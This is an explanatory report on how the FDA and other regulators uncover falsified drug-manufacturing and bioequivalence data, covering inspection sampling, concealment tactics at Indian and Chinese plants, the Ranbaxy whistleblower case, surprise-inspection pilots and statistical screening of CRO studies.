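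FDA's own classifications look much milder. In Sklamberg's figures for 2016, at most about a fifth of inspections in either country received the most serious classification. The gap may be partly because other investigators missed what Baker would have found. Another reason is that a plant can have deceptive data without receiving the most serious classification, and Eban reports that between 2013 and 2018 FDA officials downgraded that classification for more than 100 Indian plants. Baker's figures are good evidence that deception was common where he looked, and that FDA's earlier inspections had missed a lot of it.

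### How many records to open

Suppose that a fraction *p* of a laboratory's records is false, and an investigator opens *n* of them at random. Each record has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, so the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing at least one false record is therefore:

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 5 percent of the records are false, a sample of 30 will include at least one of them 79 percent of the time. If only 1 percent are false, the figure drops to 26 percent.

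| Share of records that are false | Chance with 10 records | Chance with 30 records | Chance with 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% |
| 15% | 80% | 99% | over 99.9% |

If a laboratory falsified 1 percent of its records, an investigator would need to open 299 records to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one falsified one. Even at a laboratory that falsified 5 percent, an investigator who opened 30 records would find nothing wrong about one time in five.

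These figures also assume that the investigator recognises every false record they see. An investigator who recognises only one in five has the same chance of finding a false record when 5 percent of records are false as a perfect investigator has when 1 percent are. At Able, an investigator who read only the paper records might not have recognised any false ones, however many pages they checked.

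Falsified records also tend to cluster, for example around one troublesome product. Baker told the Senate that FDA would approve 20 or more drugs from a plant if an investigator had looked at one and found it acceptable. If the data for just one of 20 drugs are false, an investigator who picks a drug at random has a 5 percent chance of choosing that one. Reading more records for any of the other 19 would not reveal the false data.

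Investigators can improve their odds of finding falsified results by choosing records that are more likely to be false. Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 injections on its computer, 100 of them connected with falsified results. An investigator filters the list for injections that analysts aborted, repeated within a day or saved outside the usual folders. The filter returns 400 injections, and 60 of them, or 15 percent, are connected with falsified results. Ten injections picked at random from those 400 have about an 80 percent chance of including at least one of the 60, while ten picked from the full list have about a 10 percent chance of including any of the 100.

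The filter misses 40 bad injections in this example, and it can't show how common falsification is across the laboratory, because the investigator deliberately looked where it seemed most likely. Someone who knows which signs investigators search for can also avoid leaving them. Random checks are therefore still useful, and FDA allows its investigators to use either method.

Investigators can search every file on a computer for some signs of falsification, rather than checking a sample of files. At a plant run by Sun Pharma, an Indian company, they found 5,301 deleted chromatograms on one computer that controlled two instruments. Many were from trial injections of batches, RAPS reported. Investigators also asked the company to retest a batch of raw material that had officially passed, and it failed under their supervision. A supervised retest is slow, but it can catch falsification that leaves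 no mark in an audit trail.

### How concealment changed

Folders called "MISC." and files called "DEMO" are easy to find once investigators know to look for them. At Wockhardt, analysts were already labeling trial injections as standards so that anyone reading the list of injections would take them for routine instrument checks. To detect this, an investigator has to open the chromatogram and check whether its peaks look like those of a pure standard or a product sample.

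Other analysts stopped a run before it could produce a failing result. *Fresenius Kabi Oncology Ltd* (2017) describes how FDA found this when it returned to Kalyani in May 2017. Analysts watched the trace on the screen as the instrument drew it, and the laboratory's written procedure allowed them to abort the run if the result seemed to be heading out of specification. The quality control manager confirmed that analysts did this when they would "expect to invalidate" the analysis later. One analyst stopped a run after an unknown impurity appeared, although the instrument had not malfunctioned. Investigators documented about 248 aborted sequences.

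Fresenius Kabi replied that the laboratory had aborted the tests for technical reasons and that the plant's ingredients met their specifications, according to RAPS's *FDA Warns Fresenius Kabi API Manufacturing Plant*. FDA did not accuse the company of fraud this time, and a rule in a written procedure is much less secretive than a hidden folder. But the effect on the records was similar, because an unfinished run gives the quality unit no final result to investigate. FDA said that an automated run should continue to the end, whatever appears on the screen.

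A laboratory can also let the test finish and then blame the result on a mistake or a fault. At Kalyani, the laboratory attributed one failing impurity result to sonication, a way of dissolving a sample with sound waves. It suggested that too much sonication had heated the solution and broken down the drug. FDA pointed out that the analyst had sonicated the solution only briefly, and that the company's own studies had found little breakdown even at extremely high temperatures. In another case, the laboratory blamed contamination without finding a source. It discarded the original failures, along with a second analyst's failing retest of one batch, and reported the average of six more retests. Judge Wolin had warned against using averages this way in 1993.

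Sri Krishna Pharmaceuticals, in Hyderabad, gave even weaker explanations. According to FDA's *Sri Krishna Pharmaceuticals Ltd* (2016), the audit trail showed that one analyst had injected eleven samples with identical or similar names between one and fifteen seconds apart, far too quickly for a normal run to finish. The analyst had deleted 28 original files. In its incident reports, the laboratory blamed pressure fluctuations and "ghost peaks", which do not come from the sample, but FDA (2016) found no evidence in the reports to support this. In another incident at the company, according to FDA Law Blog's *Another Data Integrity Warning Letter for an Indian Facility*, someone had changed the computer's clock before retesting samples.

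Analysts could also falsify system suitability tests, which check the instrument by confirming that repeated injections of the same standard agree closely enough. At Chongqing Pharma Research Institute in China, the written procedure for one such test required six injections. FDA's *Chongqing Pharma Research Institute Co., Ltd* (2017) describes an audit trail that showed seven, the last of which someone had permanently deleted. An analyst told investigators that the laboratory routinely ran more injections than it needed and deleted any undesirable ones. The instrument could then appear to pass a check that it might have failed. McDowall described the reverse trick, in which the analyst makes the check fail.

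One argument for unannounced inspections is that some laboratories have left their audit trails off between inspections. Shriram Institute for Industrial Research, an Indian laboratory that tests drugs for other companies, promised after a 2016 inspection to install audit trails. FDA (2020) found that it had not enabled them on its chromatographs until about 11 October 2019, when FDA announced its next inspection.

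Some of the methods in these cases are older than the warning letters about them. FDA later found that an analyst at Ipca Laboratories, another Indian company, had aborted an injection without giving a reason in June 2013, a month before the agency issued its warning letters to Fresenius Kabi and Wockhardt. The analyst then injected the sample again, which automatically deleted the original result, and the laboratory reported a pass. Baker sees each new trick roughly as a response to the last inspection, and told the Senate that the worst companies get better every year at hiding what they do. But investigators may simply have become better at noticing tricks that laboratories had used for years.

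FDA has also changed what it asks for after an inspection. In a later letter to Wockhardt, FDA objected that the company had reported two of three injections from one test without explaining why it left out the third. The company had then retired the instrument without reviewing the data. Wockhardt had promised to review several years of chromatography results, and FDA asked how many injections the laboratory had made in that time and how many the reviewers had examined.

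## Tips and unannounced visits

Investigators can't search a laboratory's computer until FDA decides to send them there, and FDA oversees far more plants than it has investigators. It uses a risk score to help choose most of the plants it routinely inspects. But an employee's tip probably led investigators to Able, and a former employee's tip exposed a much larger fraud at the Indian company Ranbaxy after a routine inspection had missed it.

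### Ranking plants by risk

In fiscal year 2020, FDA had enough staff for 1,500 surveillance inspections. According to GAO, it reserved 450 of these for plants that had never had such an inspection or had gone five years without one. The other 1,050 went to the plants with the highest risk scores, and about 2,700 plants had to wait.

The score combines information about the plant, its products, its earlier inspection results and the time since its last inspection. A plant that makes sterile injections ranks above an otherwise similar one that makes tablets, because a contaminated injection can cause serious injury. Congress has required this kind of ranking since 2012. Before then, FDA had to inspect American plants every two years but had no such duty for foreign ones, so it often visited a foreign plant only because a company had applied to sell a new drug made there.

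The score is better at estimating how much harm a defect could do than at finding plants that hide their failures. A plant that hides them well will have a good inspection record, which makes it look safer. Including the time since the last inspection partly corrects for this, because it eventually brings investigators back to every plant FDA knows about. A study of inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy and reported by RAPS, found that compliance tended to be worse when more time had passed since the last visit.

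The pandemic left FDA less room to choose inspections by score. Overdue plants and plants it had never inspected took up 30 percent of planned surveillance inspections in fiscal year 2020 and more than 80 percent two years later. FDA also can't rank plants it doesn't know about, and its officials told GAO that a substantial number of foreign plants had failed to register.

FDA is trying one-day visits to stretch its staff further, at sites selected by risk, including food and biologics plants. FDA says it had made about 46 of these visits by late April 2026 and that most ended with no action indicated. That may mean most of the sites were sound, but a day is very little time to search a laboratory's records.

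### What Dinesh Thakur reported

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker and sold generic drugs in more than 150 countries. In *Dirty medicine*, Eban (2013) reconstructed Ranbaxy's fraud from interviews, FDA files and more than 1,000 confidential company documents.

In August 2004 Ranbaxy's new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, learned that World Health Organization inspectors had found identical results for different patients at a contractor that tested the company's AIDS drugs. He asked Dinesh Thakur, an engineer who managed Ranbaxy's research information, to check all of the company's drugs. Thakur assigned each of his project managers a region of the world, and they compared what Ranbaxy had told regulators with the data it held.

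After ten days they had enough for a first report. Ranbaxy had fully and accurately tested only eight of 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000. Late that year Kumar told a board committee that the company had fabricated data for more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. He proposed withdrawing the affected drugs, repeating the tests and informing regulators. The directors mostly sat in silence, and he resigned within two days.

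Thakur left in April 2005, after Ranbaxy accused him of looking at pornography at work. He says the company planted the evidence. That August he emailed regulators in several countries under a false name, posing as a company scientist and writing in broken English. When nobody replied, he wrote to FDA's commissioner, and an FDA official, Edwin Rivera-Martinez, arranged a call. Ten days after the call, FDA announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy AIDS drug for children. Rivera-Martinez explained that the approval predated the tip and that only proof of fraud could reverse it.

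FDA took Thakur seriously, and in October Rivera-Martinez's division asked for urgent inspections of Ranbaxy's plants at Dewas and Paonta Sahib. Its memo advised investigators to collect documents the same day they requested them, because the informant had said that staff forged records overnight during inspections. FDA then gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice, as it usually did for inspections abroad. In January 2006 Thakur passed on a warning from former colleagues that senior managers were camped at both plants, producing documents for the investigators.

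The investigators spent five days at Paonta Sahib that February. FDA had found nothing wrong at its previous inspection there, in December 2004. This time the investigators found that staff routinely discarded raw data and that a written procedure allowed it. The chambers where the company stored drugs to test their shelf life were full of samples, but there were no logbooks to show what the samples were or when anyone had tested them. FDA also took samples of Sotret, Ranbaxy's version of an acne drug, and found that they broke down well before their expiry date.

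Thakur had told FDA which plants to suspect and how their staff deceived inspectors, which the earlier investigators did not know. The two visits are not perfectly comparable, because Ranbaxy moved production of its drugs for the American market from Dewas to Paonta Sahib in early 2005, and conditions there may have changed. But a written procedure for discarding data is hard to attribute to a busy year. The later investigators found it despite the long notice and the cover-up, which suggests that good inside information can partly make up for a lack of surprise.

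### From the tip to the guilty plea

FDA was much slower to punish Ranbaxy than to investigate it. It sent a warning letter in June 2006, ten months after Thakur's first email, and stopped considering new applications for drugs made at Paonta Sahib, but drugs already on the market stayed on sale. Armed federal agents searched the company's American headquarters in February 2007. FDA did not block imports of 30 Ranbaxy products until September 2008, including 11 it had approved after Thakur first made contact. In February 2009 it invoked the Application Integrity Policy against Paonta Sahib.

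An FDA agent who handled Thakur's case told him she was afraid of losing the case on a technicality. The commissioner told Congress that the agency had left the drugs on sale because the samples it tested met their specifications, although Sotret had not. FDA maintains that it acted appropriately on the evidence it had. Criminal charges need strong proof, but the Application Integrity Policy doesn't require FDA to prove intent. By February 2006 investigators had established that the plant discarded raw data, so it is hard to see why the agency needed three more years to use the policy.

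In January 2012 the Justice Department placed Ranbaxy under a consent decree. The decree barred the company from selling drugs in the United States from several of its Indian plants until it could show that the drugs' quality was sound, and it required independent audits. On 13 May 2013, in a separate criminal case, Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felony counts, including selling adulterated drugs with intent to defraud and lying to the government. It agreed to pay $500 million in fines, forfeitures and penalties. Prosecutors charged none of its executives. Thakur, who had filed a formal whistleblower complaint in 2007, received more than $48 million.

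The decree also let FDA extend it to other Ranbaxy plants without starting a new court case. In September 2013 the agency did this for the company's plant at Mohali, in northern India, and put the plant on import alert, after inspections in 2012 found serious manufacturing violations there. Two months later, Silverman (2013) reported in *Can FDA get tough?* that FDA was considering surprise visits to Indian plants, though he doubted that they would change much.

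Thakur's case shows how hard it can be to inform on a company. He had led a review of Ranbaxy's data and could name plants and practices, but he waited more than seven years for the outcome and paid for guards outside his home. Other employees also knew of the fraud. Kathy Spreen, an executive in Ranbaxy's American office, became suspicious when blood-level curves for the company's drugs matched those of the brand-name versions almost perfectly. She spent more than a year trying to persuade senior managers to follow the rules, then quit. She later told congressional investigators what she knew, but nothing came of it. A regulator that relies on tips will miss fraud at companies where nobody comes forward, and it may ignore the tips it receives.

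### The first surprise visits in India

FDA usually inspects American plants without warning. Foreign plants have had up to 12 weeks' notice, according to the law firm Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). FDA gave notice because investigators need visas, transport in remote areas can be unreliable, and some restricted economic zones require an escort, according to FDAnews' *FDA Begins Unannounced Inspections in India* (2022). Claims Journal reported in 2019 that Janet Woodcock, then head of FDA's drug centre, told Congress that the agency preferred surprise visits but that announced ones were more efficient.

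In 2013 Altaf Lal took over FDA's office in India and found that companies were using advance notice of inspections to fabricate records. They also arranged investigators' travel. Eban writes that hotel staff shared the investigators' itineraries with the industry and that executives from different companies passed on news in a WhatsApp group. Lal persuaded headquarters to try short notice or none for every inspection in India. From January 2014, plants got at most one business day's notice. Lal's colleague Atul Agrawal booked travel through the American embassy because people in FDA's India office had been leaking plans.

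The first visit, to a Ranbaxy plant, was scheduled for a Monday. Agrawal suspected that word had got out and moved it to Sunday. The investigators went straight to the quality control laboratory, where dozens of workers were filling in and backdating forms for the inspection they expected the next day. A notebook on one desk listed the documents they still had to forge. At another company, investigators found perfect paperwork for tests meant to show that a plant was sterile, but the samples did not exist.

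Investigators who arrive while staff are forging a form can expose the forgery without an audit trail. But the Sunday visit also suggests that even short notice is risky. One FDA investigator told Eban, "You give them a weekend, they'll put up a building." The workers apparently knew that investigators were due on Monday and were using the weekend to prepare.

Eban reports that the share of inspections with the most serious classification rose by almost 60 percent under the programme, but she doesn't give the underlying counts. According to IBTimes India, FDA issued a Form 483 after 72 percent of its Indian inspections in fiscal year 2012, 91 percent in 2013 and 78 percent in 2014 up to early August. The share of inspections that found problems therefore fell in 2014, though that year's figure includes three months before the programme began. Short notice may mainly have revealed worse problems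 at plants that would have received a Form 483 anyway.

Even a real increase in serious findings might have come mostly from FDA's choice of plants to visit rather than from surprise. Suppose that 40 percent of visits to troubled plants end in the most serious classification, compared with 10 percent of visits to ordinary plants. If a fifth of visits are to troubled plants, the overall rate is 16 percent. If half are to troubled plants the next year, the rate rises to 25 percent, a 56 percent increase with no change in how much notice plants receive. In 2014, after the findings at Ranbaxy, Wockhardt and Fresenius Kabi, FDA had good reason to concentrate on troubled Indian plants.

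Something similar happened across all of FDA's drug inspections during the pandemic. According to GAO, the share that received the most serious classification rose from 13 percent in fiscal year 2019 to 30 percent in 2021, but the number that received it did not increase. FDA had postponed most routine inspections, and a larger share of the remaining ones were for-cause inspections, which are more likely to find problems.

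The choice of investigator also matters. In June 2024 the leaders of a House committee wrote to FDA about its inspections in India and China over the previous ten years. They had found that outcomes varied enormously between investigators and that, according to the Indian newspaper Udayavani, some reported problems at all or almost all of the plants they visited. Peter Baker, who found deception at most of the plants he inspected, was working in India for much of Lal's programme. A few more visits by investigators like him could have raised the national rate.

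FDA ended the programme in the summer of 2015. Eban writes that it did so in July "without explanation", and suggests that the agency was under political pressure to approve more cheap generic drugs. GAO gives the date as August and records two official reasons: the programme had no adequate protocol or criteria for judging it, and FDA wanted to analyse the data it had collected. The first reason is fair, given how hard the 60 percent figure is to interpret, but FDA could have fixed the design and continued. Instead, fourteen months later, officials told Indian regulators and companies that routine inspections would again be announced in advance.

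### The current pilot

Congress later gave FDA $3.5 million to try again. The new pilot began in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023, according to *US FDA* (2025), by the testing and certification company NSF. It compares unannounced inspections, where plants get at most 72 hours' notice and sometimes less than an hour, with announced ones, where they get at least eight weeks. FDA plans about 250 of each. It is recording what investigators find, how much time and money each inspection takes, and what the investigators think.

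GAO reports that by May 2024, FDA had started 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced. Travel restrictions, a new visa process and new Chinese laws on espionage and national security had slowed the work in China.

Those numbers were too small to show reliably whether short notice makes a difference. If it raised the share of inspections with the most serious classification from 15 to 24 percent, an increase as large as the one Eban reported for the first programme, FDA would have about a 70 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference with 250 unannounced and 250 announced inspections. With the 110 unannounced and 32 announced inspections it had started by May 2024, the chance was about 20 percent.

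FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced visit for safety, whereas most foreign inspections used to need only one, and the agency is already short of investigators. If the visits take equally long, unannounced inspections have to produce twice as many serious findings to match announced ones per investigator, so a 60 percent increase would not be enough. FDA might still decide that the second investigator is worth sending, because a fraud that an announced visit would have missed could be very dangerous. Plants that expect surprise visits may also keep better records all year, which would not show up in a count of findings.

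FDA evaluated the first phase in India in April 2023, but GAO describes only logistical results. Twice, investigators arrived to find another country's regulator already there, which caused no difficulty. One plant had gone out of business, and another, which was on import alert, said it wasn't ready. The investigators went to other plants the next day. In January 2025 FDA was still evaluating interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing.

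The agency expanded surprise visits before it had finished the comparison. It reportedly paused the pilot after laying off thousands of staff on 1 April 2025, including many who arranged travel (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*). Five weeks later it announced plans for more unannounced inspections of foreign plants, without saying how many or in which countries. It also promised clearer rules for investigators on refusing lodging and transport from the companies they inspect. FDA had told GAO that it stopped involving plants in travel arrangements after Lal's programme, so the practice had either continued or resumed.

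In the announcement, FDA said it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as in the US, even though foreign companies had weeks to prepare. This is a good reason to inspect foreign plants closely, but it doesn't show how much more FDA would find on surprise visits. The foreign plants may have been worse, or FDA may have been choosing riskier ones to inspect.

Surprise visits have since become the norm in both countries. *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*, by FDA officials Miller and Zeta, reports that 47 percent of the India office's 139 inspections in fiscal year 2025 were unannounced, compared with 87 percent of 76 in the part of 2026 it covers. In China the share rose from 19 percent of 192 inspections to 61 percent of 114. These totals may include food and medical device inspections as well as drug inspections. The India office made about 65 unannounced inspections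 in each period, so the share there rose mainly because the office made far fewer announced ones. RAPS's *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026* reports that the number of unannounced drug inspections had risen in both countries by the end of fiscal year 2026.

Miller and Zeta say unannounced inspections are a more effective way to judge a plant's true quality, but they don't report what the inspections found. To measure the effect of surprise, FDA would need to choose the plants and investigators first and then decide at random which plants get notice. That becomes harder as announced visits become rarer. In the 2026 figures for India, only about ten of the 76 inspections were announced.

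## Statistical detection of invented trial data

FDA reviewers can find some falsified data before an investigator visits a site. A generic drug company's bioequivalence study includes blood measurements for every volunteer, and reviewers can search these for patterns that would be very unlikely in data from real people.

In a typical study, each volunteer takes the generic, or test product, on one occasion and the brand-name drug, or reference product, on another. Staff draw blood at set times, and a laboratory measures how much drug each sample contains. On a graph, the measurements form a curve that rises to a peak and then falls. Statisticians measure the height of the peak and the area under the curve, and work out the average ratio of test to reference for each measure. The study passes if the 90 percent confidence intervals for both ratios lie entirely between 0.80 and 1.25.

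Drug companies often pay a contract research organisation (CRO) to run these studies. One CRO may work for dozens of companies, so a dishonest one can undermine the approval of many drugs.

### How a laboratory rescues a failing study

*Detection of data manipulation in bioequivalence trials* (Fuglsang, 2021) describes a method of manipulation that regulators had repeatedly uncovered. The laboratory tests the first volunteers' blood and calculates an early ratio of drug levels from the generic (the test product) to those from the reference product. If the generic is failing, the laboratory analyses some of the same blood again under the numbers of later volunteers, with the test and reference labels swapped. A volunteer with a ratio of 1.36 then reappears as someone else with a ratio of 1 ÷ 1.36, or 0.74. Enough of these substitutions will pull the average towards 1. Staff may also dilute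 samples to lower a peak.

The instrument measured those samples, so its audit trail may look normal. But the swap leaves two signs in the submitted data. The ratio changes partway through the study, and some later volunteers have almost the same curves as earlier ones.

### A ratio that changes partway through

FDA found such changes in studies by two Indian CROs, Synchron and Panexcell. These are the ratios for peak concentration from its 2021 letters to Synchron and Panexcell:

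| CRO | Volunteers | Test/reference ratio | 90% confidence interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchron | 1–41 | 1.36 | 1.16–1.59 | Fail |
| Synchron | 42–72 | 0.74 | 0.61–0.89 | Fail |
| Synchron | All 72 | 1.04 | 0.90–1.19 | Pass |
| Panexcell | 1–12 | 0.71 | 0.65–0.78 | Fail |
| Panexcell | 13–24 | 1.42 | 1.24–1.62 | Fail |
| Panexcell | All 24 | 1.01 | 0.87–1.16 | Pass |

Each study passed only because its two halves, which would have failed separately, cancelled out. Judging by the confidence intervals, the gap between Synchron's two groups is about four standard errors. If FDA had fixed the dividing point in advance, genuine data would produce a gap that large in roughly one study in 10,000. FDA seems to have chosen the point after noticing the change, which makes a large gap more likely to occur by chance. Even allowing for all 71 places where FDA could have divided the volunteers,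 though, the chance is below 1 in 100. Panexcell's gap is more than seven standard errors.

Both companies blamed the natural variability of the drugs. FDA replied that variability should be spread across a whole study, but these ratios changed from one group to the next. Synchron also pointed to four of its other studies with the same pattern as evidence that healthy volunteers could produce it. FDA had already marked those studies as suspect and took them as a sign that the problem was systemic. It had also examined other firms' studies of some of the same drugs and found no such pattern.

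### Curves that match too well

FDA found 16 pairs of volunteers in the Synchron study with nearly identical curves. Laboratories routinely test some blood samples twice to check their own work, and they generally treat the two results as consistent if they differ by no more than 20 percent. FDA applied Synchron's own version of this standard to the pairs, and most points in each pair met it. The second volunteer's results were therefore about as close to the first's as a repeat test of the first volunteer's blood would have been.

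A company can dispute a match by choosing which points to compare. Synapse Labs, a CRO in Pune, told FDA that one pair of curves differed by 74 percent at the first measurable point and 183 percent at the last. FDA answered in its 2024 letter that the two curves were within 20 percent of each other at 13 of the 15 reliable points. The last point was unreliable because both concentrations were below the lowest level the laboratory could measure accurately.

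In a study of an iron product, Synapse subtracted each volunteer's natural iron level from the readings before comparing them. This can make two similar readings look very different. For example, hypothetical readings of 120 and 118 are almost the same, but subtracting natural levels of 119 and 111 leaves 1 and 7. When FDA compared the original readings for the pairs in question, one difference fell from 600 percent to 18 percent and another from 400 percent to 0.4 percent.

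### Too little variation and repeated digits

Invented data are often too regular. In one Synapse study, the ratios for the first half of the volunteers varied randomly, as FDA would expect, while those for the second half stayed close to 1. Panexcell defended some of its results as within the normal range. FDA replied that its concern was the lack of expected variation, which a check for unusually high or low values would miss.

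People who make up readings may also favour certain final digits. In 1,000 genuine readings with enough decimal places, 100 should end in each digit from 0 to 9, give or take about ten. If 150 ended in 7, a reviewer would have good reason to ask why, although an instrument that rounds its results can cause similar patterns. The test cannot detect a laboratory that measures real blood samples labelled with a false name, because the digits come from real measurements.

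### Screening software

People looking for fraud in clinical trials have traditionally checked up to 100 percent of the data, according to *The role of biostatistics in the prevention, detection and treatment of fraud in clinical trials*. A computer can compare every pair of curves in an application much more cheaply.

Fuglsang published two routines for doing this, Buster and SaToWIB. Buster plots how far each volunteer's test and reference values are from the average, and how the overall ratio changes as volunteers are added from first to last. In a study with genuine data, the running ratio fluctuates at first and then settles. In Synchron's study, it would have been about 1.36 after 41 volunteers and then fallen to 1.04. SaToWIB compares the volunteers' curves with one another to find near-duplicates.

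Buster's plots can be hard to read. In *Bust the Buster*, a post on the forum of the Austrian consultancy BEBAC, a statistician tried to reproduce the routine on a data set manipulated from volunteer 60 onwards. The test product's values moved away from the average towards the end, but the trend was not statistically significant. The ratios had also started to rise by chance before volunteer 60. One data set isn't enough to estimate an error rate, but this one shows that a reviewer could miss a real manipulation or think it started among volunteers whose data were genuine.

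FDA's own program is DABERS (Data Anomalies in BioEquivalence R Shiny), according to BEBAC (2024). In *Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications*, FDA official Ren (2026) explains that when software of this kind flags a study, reviewers examine the laboratory's repeat tests, look at studies of the same drug from other sites, and ask the applicant for an explanation. They can also request a for-cause inspection.

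Three FDA presentations describe this work: Ren's, Cui's *Data Integrity and Data Quality in Application Submissions* (2022), and Tampal's *Impact Assessment of FDA's Data Integrity Notifications to Sponsors* (2023). None gives a false-positive rate or the share of known frauds that the software detects. The confirmed cases therefore show that the software can find fraud, but not how often it flags honest laboratories.

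*Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) describes a blind test on another kind of trial, a large one in which one centre was known to have committed fraud. The software marked five centres as atypical and ranked the fraudulent one second, so an investigator working down the list would have visited another centre first. The other four may have had errors or unusual patients.

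### How often honest curves match

Suppose 40 volunteers each give one curve for the reference drug, with ten time points. Two unrelated curves agree closely at any one point with probability 0.2. If the points were independent, the chance of agreement at all ten would be:

> 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001, or about 1 in 10 million

Forty curves make 40 × 39 ÷ 2 = 780 pairs, so the expected number of complete matches is 780 × 0.0000001, or about 0.00008. On these figures, a single match would almost certainly mean that something was wrong.

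But the points are not independent. A drug's concentration rises and falls smoothly, so two people with similar levels at two hours will probably have similar levels at three. Suppose the chance of agreement is still 0.2 at the first point, but rises to 0.7 at each later point if the curves agreed at the one before. The chance of a complete match is then 0.2 × 0.7⁹, or about 0.8 percent. Among 780 pairs, we would expect about six complete matches, so finding one would be ordinary rather than nearly conclusive evidence of invented data.

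Whether 0.2 or 0.7 is the right figure depends on the drug, the sampling times and the volunteers, so a screener has to measure how often curves match in genuine trials, preferably of the same drug. FDA does something like this when it uses other sites' studies as controls. A few controls can show that 16 matching pairs are abnormal, but they are little help in judging a single match.

Fuglsang, Dogra and Sharma (2024), in *Evaluation of Incurred Subject Period Re-analysis (ISPR)*, write that no formal test for duplicate curves exists, although companies have lost hundreds of marketing authorisations because of duplicates. They propose that laboratories openly retest complete sets of samples from some volunteers. The resulting pairs of curves are duplicates by design, so they show how closely two measurements of the same blood agree. When compared by suitable methods, these pairs were more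 alike than pairs from different people, which could help to set a threshold. Fuglsang and colleagues call this only a first step towards a formal test.

The arrangement of the matches can be more convincing than their number. Each of Synchron's 16 pairs matched one of the first 41 volunteers with one of the last 31. If genuine curves had matched at random, only about half the pairs should have included a volunteer from each group. The chance that all 16 would is about 1 in 70,000, treating the pairs as independent. This calculation doesn't depend on how often genuine curves match, so it avoids the main weakness of the toy example.

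Even a well-calibrated screen produces many false alarms if fraud is rare. Suppose FDA screened 1,000 studies, of which 20 were manipulated. If the screen caught 16 of these and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the rest, it would flag 65 studies, and only about a quarter of them would be fraudulent. Requiring both a change in the ratio and several matching pairs would reduce the false alarms but miss some frauds. Follow-up is also slow. RAPS reported that in an FDA pilot, data integrity questions accounted for 75 percent of the long delays in generic drug reviews, although such delays affected only a small fraction of FDA's decisions.

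### How regulators found five dishonest CROs

The largest cases did not all begin with statistics:

| CRO | How the problem came to light | Medicines affected |
|---|---|---|
| GVK Biosciences, 2014–15 | A whistleblower, then French inspectors | About 700 forms and strengths in the EU |
| Semler, 2016 | Probably an FDA reviewer, then an unannounced inspection | All applications that relied on its studies |
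| Panexcell and Synchron, 2021 | Inspections and data analysis | 100 to 200 US applications; about 100 generics in the EU for Synchron alone |
| Synapse Labs, 2023–24 | Spanish inspection, then FDA data analysis | Almost 400 medicines in the EU |

These totals aren't directly comparable, because the GVK figure counts each tablet strength separately, and American applications and European authorisations are different units.

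At GVK's site in Hyderabad, French inspectors found manipulated electrocardiograms (recordings of volunteers' heartbeats). BEBAC credits a whistleblower with helping the inspectors. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended the suspensions in January 2015. A program that compared only blood concentrations would have missed the manipulated electrocardiograms, because they were in a different part of the record.

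Semler, in Bangalore, is probably the unnamed firm in one of Cui's case studies. An FDA reviewer noticed an unusual trend in the concentration data, and the FDA sent investigators without warning. They found that the laboratory had substituted and manipulated samples and removed data so that studies would pass. Software then identified similar curves from different volunteers. If the firm was Semler, this is the clearest of the five cases in which submitted data led investigators to a site.

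For Panexcell and Synchron, inspections and data analysis reinforced each other. CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies* reported that Austrian and German inspectors had found exceptionally similar samples from different people at Panexcell. FDA visited both CROs in November 2019 and asked them to recalculate the suspicious studies, but did not put these findings on a Form 483 at either company. After returning to the United States, FDA staff found similar anomalies in eleven more Panexcell studies and six more Synchron studies.

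In September 2021, FDA announced in *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* that it would reject all data from both firms. Tampal calls this a precedent because analysis by FDA's reviewers had driven the decision and earlier actions had covered only data from particular periods. FDA reclassified the affected generics and no longer recommended them as automatic substitutes for the brand-name drugs. According to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*, this affected more than 100 applications, and potentially 200. The European total for Synchron comes from Pink Sheet's *EMA Recommends Dozens Of Suspensions Over Flawed Synchron Studies*.

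Some drug companies objected that FDA's inspections and their own audits had found nothing wrong. FDA rejected this objection because its analysis had found anomalies in those same applications. It also refused to let companies send the stored blood to another laboratory, since a CRO that had falsified its results might also have tampered with the samples.

Spain's drug agency was the first to find the problems at Synapse Labs, and it asked EMA for a wider review. EMA reviewed more than 400 medicines, according to *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs*. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA committee recommends suspension of almost 400 medicines owing to flawed studies* reports how many of them EMA recommended suspending, and EMA's *Synapse* records that the agency confirmed its recommendation in March 2024. FDA had meanwhile identified anomalies in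 five studies submitted to it. Synapse said in its defence that several regulators, including FDA, had inspected it without detecting the anomalies.

These actions removed unreliable evidence, but not necessarily harmful drugs. Tampal reports that the FDA found no significant signs of harm or lack of effect among patients taking the Panexcell and Synchron generics. However, companies withdrew many applications, some for business reasons and others because the product turned out not to be equivalent.

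A regulator can also find duplicates that no single drug company could. Ren describes skin-absorption tests that one laboratory ran for two companies developing the same product. The curves for donor 15 in one study matched those for donor 8 in the other. FDA could compare them because it had both applications, while each company had only its own data. The laboratory may have been Raptim Research, near Mumbai, whose laboratory studies FDA rejected in March 2025 (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA uncovers 'significant' data integrity concerns at Indian CRO*).

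### China's self-check

China's drug regulator tried to make companies find the false data themselves. On 22 July 2015 it published a list of 1,622 pending drug applications and gave the applicants until 25 August to check their clinical trial data. Companies could withdraw an application, but faced penalties if inspectors later found false data in one they had not withdrawn.

By the deadline, companies had withdrawn 317 applications, or about 20 percent. Inspections followed, and within months about 80 percent of the applications that needed a check were gone, most of them withdrawn.

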